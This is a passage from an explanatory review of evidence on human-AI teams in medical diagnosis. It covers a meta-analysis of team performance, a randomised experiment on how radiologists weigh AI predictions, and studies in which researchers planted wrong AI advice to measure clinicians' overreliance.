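| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 |
| Two possible answers | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | +0.56 |
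| Several categories | 180 | +0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | +0.70 |
| Tasks using images | 164 | +0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) | +0.84 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | +0.64 |
| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | +0.60 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | +0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | +0.58 |
| Published in early 2023 | 65 | +0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | +0.81 |

The strongest predictor by far was which member was better alone. When the person was better, the team usually beat both. When the AI was better, people gained more from its help (+0.74) but ended up further below the best member (−0.54). These estimates suggest that such a team covers roughly three-fifths of the distance from the person's score to the AI's, or slightly less, though they don't use exactly the same standard deviation. The doctors in the prostate study covered about half.

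Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Participants saw a case and an AI's answer, and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
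| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One explanation proposed in the meta-analysis is that people who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is right. This is a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis pooled only performance scores and did not measure how well participants chose between their own answer and the AI's.

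Part of the pattern would appear even if people chose equally well on both tasks. Suppose the person's errors are independent of the AI's, and the team accepts any answer on which they agree. Suppose also that people keep 80% of their right answers when the AI is wrong (r = 0.8) and 40% of their wrong answers when the AI is right (f = 0.4). The team would then score 72% on the reviews, just below the AI, and 85% on the birds, above both members. The results differ because the AI alone is right on 33% of the reviews and the person alone on 15%, compared with 14% and 22% of the birds.

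The real results were further apart than that, which gives the hypothesis some support. If r was 0.9 on both tasks, f must have been about 0.53 for the reviews and 0.19 for the birds, under the same assumptions. People probably chose better on the birds, but this is a single pair of tasks, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent.

### Types of task, explanations and confidence

In this meta-analysis, people choose from a set of options or give a number in decision tasks, and produce an open-ended response, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The +0.19 for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do at least as well as people. In most of the decision tasks,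 by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

Deciding whether a patient has a disease is a choice between two answers, and tasks of that kind were among those with a large shortfall. But much diagnosis relies on images, and the average shortfall on image tasks was close to zero. The image tasks included pictures of birds and satellite photographs as well as medical scans, so neither figure is a good estimate for radiology.

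Neither telling people how confident the AI was nor explaining its answers made a significant difference. Teams averaged −0.25 against their best member with explanations and −0.21 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on these features and more on how people and AI divide the work.

That conclusion may be too strong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of 30 cases with no practice, and participants saw the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers.

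Among the comparisons with explanations, teams that received this feedback averaged +0.30 against their best member, while teams that didn't averaged −0.31. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps explanations help only people who can learn which ones accompany wrong answers. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

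They also cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline's objection that many experiments on AI advice don't give participants enough information for even an ideal reasoner to identify the right answer. In that case, as with the doctor who has no records of past disagreements, wrong answers are weak evidence of human bias.

### Objections from the referees

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' reports and the replies to them as *Peer Review Information*. The first version of the paper covered 25 studies and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. After the first round of reports, Vaccaro and colleagues dropped those experiments and greatly extended the review.

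One referee objected to judging teams by average performance. In the referee's view, either the person or the AI is usually better on average, so combining them is unlikely to raise the average. People stay involved in radiology and bail decisions because they may catch rare, disastrous errors. The referee also expected teams to beat AI less often as AI improved, partly because researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well.

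Vaccaro and colleagues replied by listing five papers in which teams had beaten both members. They also added a passage recommending metrics that take account of the consequences of each kind of error. Neither the list nor the passage changes what the −0.23 measures. The objection also depends on people catching the AI's rare errors, which needs separate evidence.

The draft used "weak synergy" for a team that beats the person alone. A second referee objected that Google and Photoshop would also count by this standard, since they help their users without benefiting in return, and Vaccaro and colleagues renamed it "augmentation". Another referee asked for separate analyses according to which member was better alone. The results were −0.53 when the AI was better and +0.39 when the person was better, close to the figures in the table.

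### Relevance to clinicians and to newer AI

Most of the participants were probably not clinicians. Some were doctors, but others were students, and 164 of the 370 comparisons used paid online crowdworkers. Vaccaro and colleagues give no separate estimate for clinicians. They compared experts with non-experts and found an average of −0.23 for both, but the experts could come from any field. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article from the researchers' own university, lists medical diagnosis among the tasks on which AI alone outperformed both people alone and human-AI teams.

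In one respect the experiments do resemble clinical practice. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The result therefore applies to the usual arrangement in hospitals but reveals very little about the alternatives. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and they averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. This was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists.
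- An AI classified the images it expected to judge better than a person would and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those people wrote alone (5.8).

The AI systems were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and the data support two opposite predictions about newer ones. Teams in the 2022 and 2023 papers did about as well as their best member, and so did teams using deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Deep learning teams averaged −0.02, compared with −0.59 for teams using simpler models. If these trends continued, the shortfall might have disappeared by now. But as AI improves, it becomes the better member on more tasks, and teams in which the AI was the better member averaged −0.54.

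The second prediction has more support, because the results varied much more with the members' relative performance than with the year or the type of AI. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested each of these features separately, so the improvement over time could reflect a change in the tasks researchers chose.

### Reviews restricted to healthcare

The scoping review by Strong and colleagues, which surveys studies without pooling their results, seems much more encouraging. It covers 140 healthcare studies from 2015 to October 2025, and 121 of them (86%) reported positive results. Among the 88 studies of diagnosis, 75 were positive, 11 neutral or mixed, and 2 negative.

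These figures are compatible with those of Vaccaro and colleagues, because the studies that made any comparison usually compared teams with unaided clinicians, which could show only augmentation. Some of the positive results concerned time saved or users' acceptance of the AI. Strong and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' quality, and they warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of how well such teams work.

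*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence, from an analysis of 52 studies in clinical settings. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, much as people in the larger meta-analysis gained more when the AI was better than they were. Clinicians also benefited more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they first made a judgement without it.

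Language models are too recent to have much affected either of the two pooled analyses. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using these models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently outperform it.

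## Radiologists randomly given AI predictions

Pooled scores show that many teams fall short of their best member, but not how the people in those teams used the AI's advice. To find out, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied whether 227 professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions. The experiment recorded the radiologists' probability estimates as well as their decisions, and 68 of them read the same X-rays with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare how much a prediction changed a radiologist's probability estimates with how much it should have. The results below come from the August 2026 revision of the paper, which was first released in 2023.

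### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. With each X-ray, the experimenters gave them the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change what an image means. For example, a white patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

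The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It had no access to the clinical history. It gave a probability for each finding but did not explain it or mark the image. Before starting, each radiologist read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a short comprehension test.

For each finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present. Unless they ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a white area where the lung should contain air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the centre of the chest).

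Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because each has a weakness that another avoids.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions | No patient is read twice, so there is no direct comparison |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember an earlier prediction |
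| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it | A second look could change the answer even without the AI |

Memory doesn't seem to have mattered much in design 2. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai. They read every X-ray along with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

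### No gain on average

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided prediction reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had some useful information that the AI lacked, and a team that combined the two predictions well could have beaten the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues scored each reading by its deviation, the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the panel's answer (0 for absent, 1 for present). With only the X-ray, the average deviation was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so they made no detectable difference, and on average the team failed to achieve even augmentation.

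Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. They also spent 4% longer on each patient. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Without the AI, the radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

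The AI's lead over most radiologists depends on trusting the panel as the reference. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. However, this reference may credit radiologists for sharing one another's habits.

The benefit of clinical history also disappeared when the reference came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. Part of the 4% may therefore come from the panel having read the same history. The AI's average effect ranged from a slight improvement (−0.006) to a clear worsening (+0.019) across the alternative references, so none showed a large gain that the main analysis had missed.

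### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The average effect was roughly zero because gains on some X-rays offset losses on others. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent (a probability below 20%), seeing the prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the AI's prediction was in the middle of the range, seeing it moved their assessments further from the panel's and led to more wrong decisions. An ideal reasoner would not, on average, make worse decisions after seeing an uncertain prediction.

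Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what the radiologist had thought without the AI. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence, because a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray varies between readings. After an unusually confident reading, the next one tends to be less confident even without an AI, which can make the AI look harmful. The AI's prediction doesn't vary in this way, so sorting by it avoids the problem.

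### How radiologists weighed the AI's evidence

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own. Their equation uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. It also uses the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, which is how many times more common that prediction is among patients with the finding than among those without it.

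log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. **Automation neglect** means that b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. **Automation bias** means that b is larger than d. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, which is strong automation neglect.

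Suppose a radiologist gives a finding a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should rise to 2.5, a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, the AI's likelihood ratio counts as 1.8 (10 to the power 0.26), and the radiologist's own odds become 0.30. Multiplying these gives odds of 0.54, so the radiologist ends up at 35%.

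*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found similar behaviour in a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations. Participants moved towards the AI's advice but kept some weight on their first opinion, even though the AI was often more accurate than people. They gave the AI more weight if they believed it was accurate and less if they were confident in their own view.

The equation also depends on which likelihood ratio the radiologist uses. An ideal reasoner would ask how much the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen on the X-ray. **Signal dependence neglect**, a more general form of correlation neglect, means treating the prediction as independent evidence even though it is based on the same image the radiologist has read. In the model by Amin and colleagues, this mistake makes a doctor react too strongly to the AI, but in general it may even move the doctor in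 the wrong direction.

### Why underweighting alone does no harm

A radiologist who only underweights the AI (b below 1, d equal to 1) always adjusts their probability in the right direction, but by too little. The AI changes the decision only if the adjusted probability crosses the threshold for action. If a partial adjustment is enough to cross it, the full adjustment would be too, so an ideal reasoner would also have changed every decision that this radiologist changes.

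The radiologists' own choices suggest that a realistic threshold for recommending follow-up is a probability of about one third, because the median radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding. Suppose that b is 0.26, d is 1 and the AI's independent evidence again has a likelihood ratio of 10. A radiologist who starts at 25% moves to 38% and correctly recommends follow-up. One who starts at 20% moves to 31% and still doesn't recommend it, which is the same decision as without the AI and a missed chance to improve.

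Ignoring shared evidence is a different mistake. A radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the chance of a finding at 30%, and the AI might then put it at 40%. Among all patients, a prediction of 40% might be three times as common in those with the finding as in those without it, because most patients without it have clear lungs and get much lower predictions. But among patients with a similar shadow, the AI might usually give those with the finding far more than 40%. A prediction of 40% could then be only half as common in patients with the finding as in those without it, so it should lower the radiologist's estimate.

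| Reasoning about the AI's 40% | Likelihood ratio used | Radiologist's probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, taking the shadow into account | 0.5 | 18% |
| Treating it as independent, with full weights (b = d = 1) | 3 | 56% |
| Treating it as independent, with the estimated weights | 3 | 39% |

At 30%, the radiologist would not have recommended follow-up, and should have become less worried after seeing the AI's prediction. A radiologist who treats that prediction as independent of their own assessment instead crosses the one-third threshold and orders an unnecessary follow-up. Automation neglect partly protects against this error because giving the AI's prediction too little weight makes the mistaken increase smaller.

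Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire if they keep ignoring the overlap between its evidence and their own. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, trusting the AI more helps a person benefit from its new information but also increases the harm from counting shared evidence twice.

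The proof that underweighting is harmless requires d to be exactly 1. The estimate is 0.88, which means radiologists also discount their own evidence slightly, and this pulls their probabilities towards 50%. A radiologist who starts at 10% would move to about 13% after seeing a prediction with no evidential value. This effect is small, but it could account for some of the harm.

### How strong the evidence for these two errors is

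The results follow the pattern that signal dependence neglect predicts. For each unaided reading, Agarwal and colleagues compared the update a radiologist would make by treating the AI's prediction as independent with the update an ideal reasoner would make. They then measured how the AI actually changed the radiologists' deviation from the panel, with a negative change being an improvement.

| Step when treating the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Observed change | Change for an ideal reasoner |
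|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, so there was almost no gain on average. The ideal reasoner's changes add up to about −0.077, roughly a third of the radiologists' unaided deviation. Some of that potential improvement probably comes from correcting the radiologists' own miscalibrated probabilities rather than from the AI's information.

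Agarwal and colleagues also fitted three versions of the equation to the data. The version with signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, had a misfit score of 3, compared with 32 and 29 for the two versions in which radiologists allow for shared evidence. It was also the only version that reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, but the same version also fitted best when they included all the findings for which the AI made predictions.

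The size of automation neglect is much less certain. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the radiologists' unaided probabilities with calibrated ones, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. These weights are almost equal, and with them the radiologist in the earlier example would reach 62% instead of 35%. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted best, although its misfit score rose to 93. The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave the AI far less weight than their own judgment.

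Radiologists lowered their probabilities, on average, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This contradicts one rival explanation, that radiologists are reluctant to rule anything out, perhaps because they fear being sued, and so adopt the AI's probability only if it is higher than their own.

Another possibility is that the radiologists misunderstood the AI's numbers. In design 1, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, but the panel judged each of the two main findings present in only about 13% to 16% of patients. This suggests that the AI's probabilities were too high, and a radiologist who took them at face value would often have overestimated the chance of a finding.

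Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of what the AI's predictions meant. The difference matters to a hospital because recalibrating the AI would easily fix the misunderstanding, but it would not teach radiologists to account for evidence that both they and the AI had used.

### Sending each case to the AI or to a radiologist

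If radiologists misuse the predictions, it may be better not to show them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI was best at each level of the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist at $10 per patient, treated the AI as free, and varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis.

For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%. In most of these, the radiologist should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. The results were similar for cardiomediastinal abnormality.

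When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist alone does better than the AI, and seeing the AI's prediction makes the radiologist less accurate. Combining the two is therefore the best choice in only a few cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

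Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, the most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best policy would send many more cases to a radiologist with the AI. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI alone would still decide 21% of cases, because a radiologist would never change its decision on them.

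These figures come from recorded readings, and no radiologist worked under such a policy. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the cases the AI was unsure about might expect more disease and read differently. The calculation also treats one finding at a time. An X-ray may show several, so a radiologist might still have to look at an image even if the AI had confidently ruled out airspace opacity.

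### Which radiologists benefited

The average effect was close to zero, but 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so a hospital might hope to give it only to those who would benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify them, using 140 of the same radiologists and 15 findings. They measured error as the distance from the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better.

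Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would improve with AI. Their unaided error did not predict it either, which is surprising because people who make more mistakes have more room to improve, and many studies report that weaker clinicians gain most.

Yu and colleagues show how such a finding can arise by chance. A radiologist who happens to read some X-rays badly without the AI will usually do better on them next time, with or without its help. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure both skill and improvement, radiologists who were unlucky the first time will look both unskilled and greatly helped by the AI.

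When Yu and colleagues analysed the data in this way, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of extra improvement. When they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. This casts doubt on studies that rank clinicians by their unaided scores and then report that the lowest scorers gained most. It doesn't undermine comparisons of junior and senior clinicians, because seniority doesn't depend on luck in a particular reading.

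The AI's accuracy on a case mattered much more than which radiologist read it. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the prediction was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points, although only 371 readings involved predictions that far off. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

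Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the role of skill using all 227 radiologists, and also measured how well they knew their own accuracy by comparing it with their average confidence. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but 98% confident on average has a gap of 8 points, and might reject good advice because they don't realise how often they are wrong.

Martin scored yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, most of them absent in most patients, and again measured each radiologist's traits on other patients. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with the same confidence gap, those one standard deviation less accurate improved 0.7 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a gap one standard deviation smaller improved 0.5 points more.

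The second relationship appears only when the analysis includes both traits, and the confidence gap alone predicts nothing. Martin's estimates imply that more accurate radiologists also tended to know their own accuracy better. These radiologists had less room to improve but were better at judging when they needed help, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

These relationships are small and fairly fragile. Neither was statistically significant in design 1 alone or in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the relationship with self-knowledge was not significant under another common measure of calibration. Martin didn't register the analysis in advance and describes the results as associations. The results give hospitals a reason to test whether feedback on their own accuracy helps radiologists use AI, but they are too weak a basis for deciding who should receive it.

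### Rejected alarms in the intussusception study

In Lee and colleagues' study of blocked bowels in young children, radiologists using the AI had much lower sensitivity but higher specificity than the AI alone. They saw the AI's scores and a coloured map of the areas that had influenced it most.

The AI flagged 40 of the 49 children with the condition. The three readers, who could see its output, flagged 25, 20 and 25 of them, so each reader dismissed at least 15 correct alarms. Among the 109 children without the condition, the AI wrongly flagged 20. No assisted reader wrongly flagged more than 8 children, so each also dismissed at least 12 false alarms.

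The results of the least experienced reader, a first-year trainee, changed most, with specificity rising from 55% to 93% and sensitivity falling from 59% to 51%. The trainee seems to have used the AI mainly as a reason to rule out the diagnosis in children. The specialist in children's radiology, with more than ten years of experience, improved by about four percentage points on each measure and still missed about half the cases.

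Automation neglect could produce this pattern. A reader who sees nothing suspicious starts with a low probability that the condition is present, and if they give the AI's alarm too little weight, that probability stays below their threshold for diagnosing it. But Lee and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so they can't rule out that the readers instead required stronger evidence before making the diagnosis. The study also had only three readers, and each read every X-ray without the AI and then again with it six months later, so practice could explain some of the change.

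Radiologists sometimes make good use of an AI's correct alarms. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes a French study of 969 patients with possible fractures, in which radiologists using AI were more accurate (97.6%) than either of two AI tools alone (92.2% and 92.7%). However, the review gives no accuracy for the same radiologists without AI, so the result doesn't establish that the team outperformed its best member.

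### How far the results apply to current practice

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment moved sliders instead of writing reports, and they knew their answers would not affect any patient. The main results also concern only two broad findings, but the average effect of the AI's predictions was still close to zero when Agarwal and colleagues included all the findings for which it made predictions.

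The age of the AI is a more serious limitation. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities. A more accurate system would make fewer of the errors that misled radiologists, but it would also widen the performance gap between the AI alone and a radiologist who gives it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their advice to have radiologists and AI work separately may not hold for generative AI. A system that describes its findings and their locations might help a radiologist recognise when both are relying on the same evidence, which a percentage alone cannot do.

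The radiologists also had little opportunity to learn. They saw 50 examples beforehand but no correct answers during the experiment, and most finished in a single session. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over a much longer period, as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%.

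Radiologists' reliance on an AI can therefore change a great deal with experience. Their rising agreement with the AI could mean that they had learned when to agree, or that they had stopped checking its alarms carefully. Patient mortality did not change, so it doesn't show which happened.

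## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

Researchers can test whether clinicians still check an AI's advice by giving them advice known to be wrong. They take cases with a known diagnosis, plant errors in the AI's output for some of them, and measure how often clinicians who would have been right on their own give a wrong answer. In the 1,000-case example, this rate of overreliance is 1 − r. Many of these studies call it automation bias, a term Agarwal and colleagues use more narrowly.

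Real AI systems make too few mistakes for a small study to collect many of them, which is why researchers plant them. The experiments therefore show how susceptible clinicians are to wrong advice, but not whether an AI does more good than harm. That also depends on how often it is wrong:

net effect = (1 − e) × gain from good advice − e × loss from bad advice

Here e is the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. The researchers set e in the experiments below, often between 30% and 50%.

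### How far wrong advice pulls clinicians

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

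| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The columns compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not aided readings with unaided ones, so the gap between them combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers.

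A smaller experiment does have an unaided baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times.

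In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested an AI that was systematically wrong. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to have caused each patient's sudden breathing failure. Two cases came without AI predictions. Six more came with them, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

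Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. The Hospitalist reported that most of that loss was in specificity, so the clinicians were mainly accepting diagnoses that the patients did not have. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray behind each prediction. When the model was biased, the map highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The accuracy of these clinicians still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between them and the clinicians who saw no heat map could be due to chance.

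If these figures held in a hospital, the AI without heat maps would do more good than harm unless more than about 20% of patients got biased predictions. But the errors would all fall on the same kind of patient, so an AI that improved diagnosis on average could still make it much worse for people over 80.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, 2020) tested good and faulty advice on the same task. In the study, 302 people, more than half of them qualified dermatologists, sorted pictures of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's probability for every diagnosis and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. In a further test with 155 of these people, the researchers swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Accuracy rose by a median of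 9.5 points with the real probabilities but fell by a median of 6.3 points with the faulty ones, and experts lost accuracy too.

*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026, *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*) reports a trial in which 60 dental teachers and 62 students examined X-rays for bone loss where a tooth's roots divide. Participants without AI were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for those who saw AI marks on the image and 84.4% for those who read its advice as text. These differences were not statistically significant. Students who saw the marks agreed with wrong advice more often on certain difficult cases, but a result from a few selected cases is weak evidence when the trial as a whole found no clear effect.

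### Doctors who could see the outcomes

Doctors sometimes find out later how their patients fared, and this might teach them that an AI is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors, although they treated fictitious patients rather than diagnosing them. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as not very sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

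In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

The outcomes would even have appeared to support the labels. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. To avoid being misled, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients, about 27 in one group and 17 in the other. With so few, a 20-point difference could easily arise by chance, or a real one could go unnoticed. Nobody had told the doctors whether the AI had been tested, so keeping some faith in it was not clearly unreasonable.

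In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer was 0. The first rating is close to 70, so perhaps they judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without comparing them with untreated ones. The gap between the two ratings shows that the AI's labels influenced the doctors. But all the doctors saw the labels, so their belief that the drug worked at all may have had little to do with the AI.

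### Endoscopists who followed good advice more than bad

*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) found that endoscopists made much better use of advice. In the study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 video clips, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI tool. The correct diagnoses came from examining the tissue under a microscope. Seeing the AI's advice multiplied the endoscopists' odds of being right by 3.48 when the advice was correct and divided them by 1.85 when it was wrong. For an endoscopist with a 70% chance of being right alone, correct advice would raise the chance to 89% and wrong advice would lower it to 56%.

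Bad advice therefore did harm here too, but good advice was more common and helped more than bad advice hurt. The team outperformed both of its members. The endoscopists' success in Campagner and colleagues' collection seems to come from this experiment.

The errors in this experiment were the AI's own rather than planted, which may partly explain the result. The tool updated its diagnosis as the video played and sometimes gave none, so the endoscopists could take an unsteady output as a sign of uncertainty. Reverberi and colleagues found that the endoscopists did weigh their own opinion and the AI's by how reliable each seemed in the case at hand. Tschandl and colleagues removed any such sign when they swapped the AI's probabilities, because a wrong diagnosis could then look as certain as a right one. Planted errors may therefore make clinicians seem worse at spotting bad advice than they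 are. They could also make clinicians seem better, since a real AI tends to go wrong on cases that mislead doctors as well, whereas a diagnosis picked at random should be easier to reject.

### Three mechanisms behind a wrong answer

Wrong advice could mislead a clinician in at least three ways, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

| Mechanism | What happens | Observation that would identify it |
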